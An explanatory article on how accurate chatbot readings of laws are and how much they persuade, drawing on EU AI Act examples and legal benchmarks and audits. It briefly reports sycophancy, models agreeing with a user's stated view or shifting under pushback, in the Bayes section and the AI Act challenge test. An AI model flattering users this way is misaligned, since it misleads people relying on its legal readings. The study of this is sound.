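# Chatbot Readings of Laws and Regulations in Public Arguments: How Accurate They Are and How Much They Persuade

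## What a chatbot reading of a law is, and how accuracy and persuasion are measured

A chatbot reading of a law is a statement by an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, of what that law requires, permits or means. People in disputes have long quoted statutes and lawyers. Now they also ask a chatbot and quote its answer in blog posts, letters to newspapers and replies to other people's comments. How often these answers are right is a separate question from how much they persuade readers, since a wrong answer can be as convincing as a right one.

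In March 2026, the Texas blogger Mark Steger (2026) used a chatbot's reading of a law against his city council. He wrote that members would "run the risk of violating the Texas Open Meetings Act" if they deliberated behind closed doors, and advised them to "do things in the open like ChatGPT told you to do". He told his readers that he was not a lawyer and that much of his research came from ChatGPT. He had asked it for citations from Texas law, opinions of the state's Attorney General, examples from other cities and guidance from the Texas Municipal League. He read the relevant citations himself and posted a key question with ChatGPT's detailed answer.

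That is a careful use by most standards, but a lay reader of the post still has to decide how much to trust the answer.

### What a legal rule is made of

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency or other body makes under a statute. In the EU, though, some laws called regulations function as statutes. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but the European Parliament and the Council passed it as legislators.

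One sentence of a statute rarely settles a question. For example, the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems qualify under Article 6(1), because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I. Others qualify under Article 6(2), because Annex III lists their use, such as sorting job applications. Article 3(14) defines "safety component". In the amended wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, Article 6(1a) makes an exception for systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes, and Article 6(1b) removes that exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A reader who skips one of these cross-references from one article to another, or to an annex, can reach the opposite answer.

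A law may enter into force on one day but bind people only from a later one, called its date of application. The AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The governing provision is the article or section that decides a question for a particular place, date and set of facts.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model has no access to anything published after its training ends, and it does not look statutes up. It produces wording that fits its training, which can include a plausible section number for a section that does not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which other software fetches legal text or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval helps only to the extent that it finds the right text. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory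 Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested several systems on the AI Act, one of which worked from five retrieved excerpts per question. If a relevant exception is not in those excerpts, the model answers without it.

### Three questions to ask of any reading

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should ask whether a legal claim has "warrant". By this they mean a relation between the claim, the source offered for it and the legal context. The source must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current, and have the legal status that the answer gives it. For somebody looking at a posted reading, these conditions come down to three questions:

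- Does the cited source exist?
- Does its text support the claim?
- Does it govern this place, date and case?

A reading that fails on existence contains a fabricated citation, the best-known kind of chatbot error and the easiest to catch, since a search will usually expose it. A reading that fails on support contains an unsupported citation, in which the source is real but does not contain the claim. Checking for this requires reading the cited passage. The Altamont Enterprise's *I believe AI is effective in understanding legal issues with town business*, a letter in a New York newspaper, cites section 30 of the state's Town Law for the clerk's role as custodian of records, then argues that only board members may propose motions. The citation alone does not show whether the rule about motions also comes from section 30 or from somewhere else.

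Whether the source governs is the hardest of the three, because the provision that makes a reading wrong is often not the one it cites. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the case of someone who has lost a federal civil suit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure does set a 30-day limit, which would apply if the opponent were a private company. The rule is real and on topic, so an answer that cites it looks sound. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, so the wrong answer could lead someone on day 40 to give up an appeal they still have.

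Their small pilot applied such checks to 18 answers, three for each of six questions, with 42 pairs of claim and source in total. Because the researchers wrote the answers by hand and designed the questions to be tricky, the pilot shows that an answer can pass the existence check and fail the others, but not how often real chatbots' answers do so.

The last question also covers a source's legal weight. Steger asked for a statute, Attorney General opinions, municipal guidance and examples from other cities. The statute binds the council, but another city's practice doesn't and is at most an example of courtesy.

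### The start date of the AI Act's high-risk duties

Suppose that in December 2026 someone arguing about an employer's CV-screening software posts, "The AI Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026. See Article 113."

Article 113 exists and is the correct article, since it covers entry into force and application. Under its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with a few exceptions. The only exception for high-risk systems was Article 6(1), which was to apply from 2 August 2027. Annex III systems, which include CV screening, therefore fell under the general date, so the original text fully supports the claim.

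It no longer applies. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Under its Article 4, it took effect on the third day after publication, 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Article 1(40) of the amending law replaces point (c) of Article 113 and sets new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules.

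| Rules | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency rules (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for some existing systems |

The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, records the same postponement for Annex III. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement was made because technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

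The error is easy to make because the old sentence is still in the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* has the amended text, which still contains the words "It shall apply from 2 August 2026", followed by the exceptions. A sceptic who checks the quotation there will find it, but will learn that the date does not cover CV screening only by reading on to point (c) and following its cross-reference to Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does list the transparency rules and much of the enforcement as starting that day, so "most of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026" is a fair statement.

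Retrieval does not guarantee an up-to-date answer, because old pages stay online. DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act*, a page from a German data protection firm, has an "AI-generated summary" that gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties. The summary accurately reflects the text below it, which is the original version of the article. An earlier version of the European Commission timeline had the full roll-out finishing by 2 August 2027, while the current one has 2 August 2028. A chatbot that fetched either page could return the old schedule and cite a reputable source for it.

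Whether the corrected date applies depends on the facts of the case. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. So "2 December 2027" may be the wrong answer for an employer whose software has been in place, unchanged, since 2025.

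### Settled questions and open ones

For a given system on a given day, the start date has one right answer, the one in the governing provision. "The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026" was a correct reading on 26 July 2026 but an incorrect one on 27 July. Virgolin and colleagues scored each system against expert answers based on the law as of 1 May 2026, and left the amendment out of scope. On any question the amendment affects, an up-to-date answer could therefore differ from the expert answer even if neither contained a careless mistake.

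Other questions have no settled answer. The amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Where that is not a system's purpose, the ban on supplying it depends on whether such output is "reasonably foreseeable" and whether the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, and courts have not had time to settle how these terms apply, so two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the same filter is adequate. Lawmakers sometimes admit to leaving this kind of gap. In the recitals of the amending law, they concede that the original definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for companies to tell whether their systems fell under it.

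A reading of such a question can still be right or wrong about the state of the law, though not about who would win. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a question "unsettled" when valid sources conflict or no controlling source decides it. They would give a model credit for reporting the conflict and penalise it for presenting a contested argument as settled advice. They accept one-sided argument if it describes current law accurately, is presented as argument and discloses opposing authority.

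Posted readings often blur this distinction. Steger's post refers to a "risk" of breaking the law, which suits an open question, but elsewhere describes openness as something that happens to "clearly be the law", a different claim that needs different evidence.

### Measuring whether readings are right

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, but it can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot assesses 100 planned closed meetings, of which 20 would be unlawful. It calls 25 unlawful and is right about 15 of those. It also correctly calls 70 meetings lawful, so its accuracy is 85%. Its precision, the share of its "unlawful" verdicts that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the unlawful meetings that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A chatbot that called every meeting lawful would have 80% accuracy and zero recall.

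Legal answers usually have several parts, so researchers also score them point by point. Virgolin and colleagues wrote up to five required points for each of 110 questions on the AI Act and reported two figures:

Loose correctness = required points that are right ÷ all required points

Strict correctness = questions with every required point right ÷ all questions

One of their questions asks when a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk", and whether all the conditions must hold at once. The answer key has four points, and the last is that either of two conditions is enough. An answer that gets only the first three scores 75% on the loose measure and 0% on the strict one. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of points. If a chatbot gets each point right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).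 The strict measure is more relevant to a reader who will act on the whole answer.

They scored the cited articles separately. Their "reference correctness" is recall, the share of the expected articles that the answer cites. Their "reference conciseness" resembles precision in that it falls with each irrelevant citation, but missing articles do not lower it. One hard question, about a gas supplier that adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand, has six expected references. An answer that cites three of them plus one irrelevant article has a recall of 50%, a precision of 75%, and a conciseness score of six sevenths, or 86%.

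### Measuring belief, and how far it should move

Persuasive effect is the average change in belief or attitude compared with a control group, in percentage points. If people who saw no chatbot reading put the chance that a closed meeting is unlawful at 40%, and similar people who saw one put it at 52%, the effect is 12 points. This figure does not measure whether the reading was correct. Discrimination takes correctness into account by measuring how much more people believe correct readings than wrong ones. If they rate correct readings 65% likely to be right on average and wrong ones 60%, discrimination is 5 points.

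Some movement is reasonable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount. Let p be the probability that the reader gave the claim beforehand. Let t be the chance that the chatbot affirms the claim if it is true, and f the chance that it affirms the claim if it is false. After an affirmative reading, the reader's probability should be:

p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

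If a reader starts at even odds and the chatbot is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims, then p is 0.5, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, and the result is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%. A shift of 40 points would be correct, and ignoring the reading would be a mistake.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. A reader who has good reason to give the claim only a 10% chance beforehand should give it 50% after the same reading. The value of f depends on how the poster got the answer. Language models tend to agree with the view their user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. If a leading question makes the chatbot affirm true claims 95% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, a reader who starts at even odds should end at about 70%. A poster who asks several times and shares only the answer they wanted also raises f, and readers of the post generally can't tell whether the poster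 did either of these things.

Checking a citation provides further evidence, which can be weighed with the same arithmetic. Suppose 99% of right readings and 90% of wrong ones cite a real source. Then finding that the source exists should raise a reader's confidence in the reading only from 90% to about 91%. Checking whether the source governs the question can provide much stronger evidence. In the Article 113 case, reading on to point (c) is enough to refute the claim.

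A reader can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still lack discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct readings from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a reader gives each of its readings 90% credence, the reader is well calibrated on average but believes the wrong readings as firmly as the correct ones.

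## Tests against an answer key: how often the readings are right

The worked examples above assumed a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Researchers estimate the real figure by writing legal questions, having experts decide the correct answers in advance, and scoring a model's answers against them. The result depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the second quarter of 2026, answered 89% of the questions fully correctly in one test that year and 40% in another.

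### The first tests

Researchers still cite two older studies. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models direct questions about US federal court cases. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time and tended to accept false premises in a question. Sellers of legal software said retrieval would fix such errors, but in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that commercial research tools using it still produced false or unsupported statements on 17% to 33% of queries.

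Those figures describe software from 2023 and 2024. They also count false statements, whereas most newer tests measure whether an answer contains everything it should, so a 2026 model can fail one without writing anything untrue.

### 110 questions on the EU AI Act

The AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary question about a single law. The German regulatory affairs company regenold GmbH paid for the test and ran it as a public challenge between May and August 2026. All three authors list regenold as an affiliation. The paper does not describe what the company sells, so readers cannot tell whether it competes with the firms it tested. The organisers approached about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, but only five entered, and makers of weak products may well have stayed away.

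One author wrote or edited the questions and required points, and a second reviewed them. GPT-5.4 then marked each point pass or fail, three times per answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of these judgments, 35 of them on correctness, and agreed with all 50. The organisers also ran three general-purpose systems for comparison. Two used GPT-5.5, and the third was a search-integrated model from early 2025, made by a US company not named in the paper.

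| System | Every point right | Every point right after a challenge | Right article cited | Right paragraph cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialist) | 90.3% | 87.0% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs (specialist) | 89.1% | 86.4% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI (specialist) | 81.2% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 70.8% |
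| Anonymous company (specialist) | 80.6% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Older search-integrated model | 70.9% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab (specialist) | 62.7% | 61.8% | 87.5% | 66.0% |

GPT-5.5 with web search got 98 of the 110 questions fully right, and the older model, from about a year earlier, got 78. Three of the five entries built specially for the AI Act did worse than both versions of GPT-5.5.

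The last two columns, which come from the mode without a challenge, show how precisely each system located the law. GPT-5.5 with web search named 99% of the expected articles but only 90% of the expected paragraphs. The older model named 83% of the articles and 54% of the paragraphs. The exact paragraph matters to anyone checking a posted reading, because an article of the AI Act can have many paragraphs with different rules for different people.

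In the second mode, each system first received a scripted conversation about the AI Act and then the question. After it answered, a simulated user replied that the answer was probably wrong and might contain hallucinations, and asked the question again. The organisers scored only the second answer. They expected the objection to lower scores through sycophancy. GPT-5.5 with web search got about five fewer questions right, while the older model got about six more right and the anonymous company's system about five more. For systems whose first answers were poor, the objection seems to have worked as a request to try again. The simulated user never proposed a different answer, so this was milder pressure than a person insisting on a particular reading.

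The systems missed at least one required point on 31% of the questions that the annotator had marked as hard, compared with 16% of the medium ones and 17% of the easy ones. The simplest explanation is that hard questions had more required points (3.7 on average, against 1.8 for easy ones), which gave the systems more chances to leave something out. The systems missed individual points at almost the same rate in both groups (12.6% for hard questions and 13.0% for easy ones), and once the researchers controlled for the number of points, the link with difficulty was no longer statistically significant. With only 18 hard questions, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

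One of the most-failed questions asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer key requires a clear no. Eight systems answered in two modes, each answer was marked in three rounds, and 45 of the 48 judgments were fails. Pharos Labs' system, the best overall, began its answer with "Not necessarily." The recitals of the AI Act list duplicate detection among the narrow tasks that can avoid the high-risk label. But under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so "not necessarily" is a defensible reading. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the result may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

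The other is the question about the gas supplier that adapts a vendor's system and launches it under its own brand. The supplier then has a provider's duties under Article 16 and, because it also uses the system, a deployer's duties under Article 26. On this point, 39 of 48 judgments were fails. Pharos Labs' answer covered Article 16 but left out Article 26. Unlike "not necessarily", that omission would harm a company by leaving it unaware of half of its duties.

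The scores may be too high, because the judge looked only for the required points and would still pass an answer that contained all of them but added a false claim. Nor could readers have spotted the errors from the tone of the answers. On professional tone, 99.2% of the judgments were passes, and even the system that got fewer than two-thirds of the questions fully right sounded like a competent adviser.

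### Yes-or-no questions about 50 states

Unemployment insurance in the United States has a federal framework and a separate statute in each state. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare the state laws in a publication of about 200 pages, mostly tables, which takes a team around six months to update. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned those tables into a set of questions and answers called LaborBench. For example, one table lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. From this table, Hariri and Ho generated a question for every state, answered "yes" for the listed states and "no" for the rest.

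They tested small or mid-sized models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each with retrieval, and the best got about two-thirds of the answers right. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) gave 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, whose makers say they can survey all 50 states in minutes. They also tested STARA, a research system from their group at Stanford. STARA splits a legal code into sections, attaches to each section the definitions and cross-references it depends on, and has a language model judge whether the section answers the question.

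| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Best standard retrieval system, 2024 models | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| STARA, key corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. A program that answered yes to every question would find every provision, so its recall would be perfect, and its F1 of 0.67 would beat both commercial products. But it would get only half the questions right, so the baseline for accuracy is 50%, not zero. Westlaw AI's 58% is eight points above that baseline.

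The comparison may be even less favorable to the commercial tools. Westlaw AI gave 596 false yeses, and its 50% precision implies about as many correct ones. Given its 91% recall, the key would then contain roughly 650 yeses, or 40% of the questions. (Lexis+ AI's figures give 45%.) A program that always answered no would then have an accuracy of 55% to 60%, level with Westlaw AI. One that always answered yes would have an F1 of around 0.6, slightly below Westlaw AI's. Whether the commercial tools beat the baseline therefore depends on the baseline and the measure, but Westlaw AI is not far ahead in any of these comparisons.

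The two products erred in opposite directions. Westlaw AI answered yes to most questions, so a yes from it was weak evidence that a provision existed. Lexis+ AI missed seven in ten of the provisions in the key, so when it left out a state, that was weak evidence that the state had no such provision. On 24 questions, asking Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50 changed 12 answers and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI was at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their prompts.

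When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, many were correct. The Department of Labor's lawyers had listed ten states with self-employment programmes, which let people draw benefits while they start a business. STARA found nine of those and five more, and all five were real. For California, the official table gave financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment of benefits paid by mistake, but section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also provides for waivers for fairness and where the employer induced the overpayment. Of the 181 yes answers that the key had marked wrong, 135 were provisions that the official compilation had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

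That correction was one-sided, because the researchers rechecked every false yes from STARA, which their own group had built, but only samples from the commercial systems, which had too many to check in full. The samples suggest that Westlaw AI would have gained little from a full recheck, as only 5 of its 47 apparent errors on three questions were really correct, compared with 7 of 9 for STARA. Nobody rechecked for provisions that both STARA and the government's lawyers had missed.

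### Open questions across US law

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test than yes-or-no questions on a single topic, and closer to what most people who argue about law want to know. It has 413 open questions on US law, from family and immigration law to health regulation. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed them, spending about four hours on each. The answer key breaks each correct answer into required points, 9.4 on average. An answer counts as right only if it contains all of them and every source it cites checks out.

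Thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, worked on each question for up to three hours with web search, a database of court decisions and tools for reading documents. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, getting 42.9% of the questions fully right. GPT-5.5 got 40.0%, and the weakest model got 12.6%. With partial credit, the models earned between 68% and 86% of the available points.

GPT-5.5 scored 89% on the AI Act questions and 40% here, largely because the questions here have more required points. The AI Act questions had about 2.6 each, and GPT-5.5 with web search got 94.4% of those points right. If it kept up that rate over the 9.4 points per question here, with independent errors, it would get all of them right 58% of the time. The rest of the gap reflects the breadth of the task, since the model had to find its sources among a whole country's statutes, regulations and court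 decisions instead of in one document. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, had a pass rate of 20.4%, against 29.9% for the others.

The partial-credit figure probably overstates the accuracy of a single sentence quoted from an answer in an argument, because people quote the conclusion. The models missed at least one of the points that the attorneys had marked as most important, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of the questions.

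The models did much worse without tools. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% correct to 8.7% and GPT-5.5 from 40.0% to 6.8%, and the worst model with tools beat the best model without them. A chatbot that answers from memory is therefore a much poorer source than the same model when it searches, and readers often can't tell from a pasted answer whether it searched. Among models with tools, more tool calls did not mean more correct answers. Kimi K2.6 made 112 calls per question and got 15.5% right, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 and got 42.9% right.

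Outright invention seems to be a smaller part of the problem than it was with the tools of 2024. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer included every required point and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the source it claimed. Incomplete answers and wrong conclusions were far more common.

Vals AI, the San Francisco evaluation company that built the test, keeps scoring new models on 208 of the questions, which it does not publish. On 5 November 2026, its public leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 55.8%, just ahead of three models tied at 55.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, the leader a few months earlier, was at 43.8% on the same set. Progress within product lines is easier to see in cheap, fast models. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 18.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 38.9%. But a newer model isn't always better, as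 GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.1%. With 208 questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the order of the top four models means little.

The top-scoring model took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question. People in an online dispute are more likely to use something that replies in seconds, and several of the small models on the list score below 15%. The average score across all models was 49% on health law and 16% on family law, where even the best model got fewer than half of the questions right.

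Chatbots score much higher on easier tests with short, self-contained questions. Vals AI's leaderboard for *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks by academics and lawyers, ranks Claude Fable 5 first, at 88.6%. The same model scores 49.5% on the research questions. Both figures are accurate, so someone defending or attacking a chatbot's reading can cite whichever suits their argument.

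### Compared with lawyers

A score of 55% or 89% is hard to judge without knowing how a person would score. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers from a US firm on 200 research questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the anonymised answers, with 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

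The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the legal products. The legal products did about six points better than ChatGPT on sources. These scores are averages of graded marks, so 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors.

AI products outscored the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, partly because their answers were longer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the AI products described the general rule, the exceptions and the relevant cases, and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers gave a short answer that left out most of the exceptions and scored 18%. Vals AI notes that lawyers tend to write briefly for clients and may have lost marks for it. The lawyers also had fewer zero scores, which suggests that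 their weaker answers were more often incomplete than wrong.

The comparison calls for caution because Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested, and companies could withdraw their products before publication. Vendors that had signed up for an earlier round chose not to take part. The ChatGPT tested, from July 2025, is also several generations old. Even so, the lawyers' answers to the same questions weren't reliably better, which makes it difficult to dismiss a reading just because a chatbot produced it.

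### How the readings go wrong

The tests contain enough worked examples to sort the errors into types. The easiest type to understand is the model's failure to find a relevant provision. South Korean fire-safety law requires extra equipment, such as sprinklers, for "windowless" floors, meaning those whose openings make up no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area. The fire-safety decree contains this rule, but a decree under the Building Act sets out how to measure floor area. A search for "windowless floor" will find the first decree and may well miss the second.

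Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested what models do in that situation. They had GPT-4o generate multiple-choice questions that can be answered only by reading two linked provisions together, and kept 3,395 after filtering. With both provisions in front of them, five models got between 79% and 86% right. The researchers then withheld the second provision and added the option "cannot be determined", which became the correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time and the four other models between 43% and 54%. Otherwise they picked a definite answer that the text did not support. Two models that the researchers trained further on legal texts got better at answering with full information but worse at recognizing when information was missing. All these models are old, and the newest ones may well abstain more often, but the test shows that a model can score well on ordinary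 questions and still give unsupported answers when a relevant provision is missing.

Layers of rules make the right provision harder to find. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, built a test from Korean research-funding rules that run through five levels, from a statute down to a practitioner's manual. They also found that existing systems already perform near their ceiling on US health-privacy rules, which have a flat structure. STARA missed some provisions because its operators, to save computing time, first filtered the state codes by keyword, which removed provisions with unusual phrasing before the model could read them. Two questions, on part-time work search and on coverage of nonprofit employers, account for 24 of its 69 misses.

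A second type of error is misreading or overlooking an exception. Most of the systems in the AI Act test did badly on a question about high-risk systems already on the market before the start date. Many answers included the special rule for public authorities, covered above, but left out the large EU databases listed in Annex X, which the Act also covers. Of 48 judgments, 36 were fails. Exceptions can also be narrower than they look. Under the Utah Code, when the department's own error causes an overpayment of benefits, the department "may not recover attorney fees and costs". Afane and colleagues use this as an example of a partial waiver, because the person still has to repay the benefits, though someone who quotes only that sentence could easily believe the opposite.

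Westlaw AI's characteristic error was confusing similar concepts. One LaborBench question asks whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. For Alaska the correct answer was no. Westlaw AI answered yes and cited four provisions, on deductions for child support, arrangements between states, the recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and how the food-stamp programme collects its own debts. All four are real and close to the topic, but none authorises the deduction. A reader who checked only that the citations exist would have been more convinced of the wrong answer. Similar wording can also mislead a model. Hariri and Ho report that Gemini gave Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, though both thresholds are 20 days, each in a different week.

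The lawyers' advantage in the Vals comparison was clearest on a problem of this kind. The question was what happens under California law if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised the terms as private investment vocabulary and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a question about real estate.

The tools rarely cited the law of the wrong place outright, though in two cases STARA answered a question about one state with a provision from another. Questions that involve several places at once caused trouble more often. On the 14 such questions in the Vals comparison, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's did not drop. One of them was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The answer key lists three, including Colorado, which had already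 passed a law to repeal its programme from 1 July 2025. None of the legal products identified Colorado.

The fifth type, outdated text, can come from the current law as well as from an old web page. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA answered that the state uses a weekly wage method and quoted the relevant section, including the words that limit the method to benefit years beginning before 1 October 2000. Michigan's code keeps the expired rule as a historical record, so STARA cited the current code but gave an answer about 25 years out of date. In South Korea, a 2022 reform split the national fire-safety code in two. According to Chae and colleagues, search engines often rank pages with the old code first because people have clicked on them for years.

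On Legal Research Bench, questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average, with a pass rate of 28.7%. However, Drozdov and colleagues wrote a date into questions where the law might change and told the models to answer as of that date. Most people who ask a chatbot about a law don't think to include a date.

### What an answer key cannot show

Drozdov and colleagues included a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which excludes questions that require judgment under uncertainty. Many public disputes are about such unsettled questions, and a scoring system built from required points can penalise a reading for reporting that the law is unsettled. In the AI Act test, "not necessarily" answers lost marks for hedging even though the law itself contains a condition. High scores on a test with an answer key are therefore weak evidence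 that a model can tell an open question from a settled one.

Attorneys who agree on the law do not always agree on whether an answer has stated it. In a check of 341 required points on Legal Research Bench, attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. GPT-5.4, the benchmark's judge, matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of them. Differences of a few points between models' scores can therefore easily come from the marking.

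Test questions are also better posed than real ones. They name the place and often the date, and the Vals questions included instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." A person in a dispute may leave out the fact that decides the case, or ask the question in a way that assumes the answer. When the Vals team found that two of their questions named the wrong jurisdiction, they reran one and dropped the other. Three of the four AI products, and the lawyers, had noticed the mistake in the dropped question and answered under the correct law. Noticing such mistakes matters most with careless questions, but it did not count towards the scores because the mistake was an accident.

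LaborBench's prompts did not say whether an expired rule still printed in the code should count as a yes, and Afane and colleagues attribute many of STARA's 44 remaining reasoning errors to that ambiguity. In their example of a prompt shortened for Westlaw AI, the short version asks about a different matter from the full one. This may be an error in the appendix, but if the researchers used the prompt in that form, Westlaw AI lost marks because it was given the wrong question.

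Answer keys also contain errors, and a model that reads the law correctly will lose marks for them. The AI Act test may have some that nobody has corrected. One question is about the duties that apply to systems that interact directly with people, and the exceptions to those duties. The key requires citations to Article 50(1) and Article 50(4), although Article 50(1) contains both the duty and its exceptions, and Article 50(4) is about deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. All eight systems missed at least one expected reference in both modes. Another question is whether a provider who learns of a risk must take corrective action at once, investigate the causes at once, or do both. The answer in the key is both. Pharos Labs' system was marked wrong for answering that immediate corrective action depends on the provider's system being non-compliant, which is close to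 the wording of Article 20(1).

In LaborBench, correcting the answer key cut STARA's apparent error rate from about one question in six to about one in twelve. The errors in the key came from a team of specialist government lawyers, whose tables people would normally accept as an authority in an argument. Of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent errors, 42 were real, which suggests that an official summary is usually safer to trust when a chatbot's reading conflicts with it. But the summary is also an interpretation, and the only way to settle which is right is to check the text of the statute.

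## Audits of the chatbots that the public uses

Unlike a benchmark, which starts from an answer key, an audit starts from a problem that somebody without a lawyer might have. Researchers put the problem to the chatbots that person is likely to use and ask people who work in the field to judge the whole reply, including what it leaves out. Few audits of legal answers do all of this. Some teams write the questions themselves or generate them with a model. Others query the model through its application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use, instead of through the app on a user's phone. Audits are therefore better at showing what kinds of mistakes people run into than how often they do.

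### How often chatbots give legal advice

In the United States, anyone may explain in general terms what a law says, but usually only a licensed lawyer may apply it to another person's situation. Doing that without a licence is the unauthorized practice of law. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, November 2026), by a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether chatbots do this. The team collected 65 court cases about nonlawyers who had practised law without a licence in immigration, bankruptcy, foreclosure, personal injury and family law.

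The researchers rewrote each case as a conversation in which the user sends three messages. One case involved an Ohio company that drafted a court filing for a couple facing foreclosure. In the test, the user describes the couple's situation and asks which documents to file, then asks the chatbot to write them, then asks for legal authorities to cite. A reply counts as information if it only explains how foreclosure works, and as advice if it names the document this couple should file or supplies any wording for it.

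The team ran the conversations on 23 models, three times each, with and without the user's state, which produced 26,910 responses. Six of the models were the free default and the top paid option from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other 17 were models that anyone can download, dating back to 2023, which stood in for the chatbots of earlier years because companies soon withdraw their old models.

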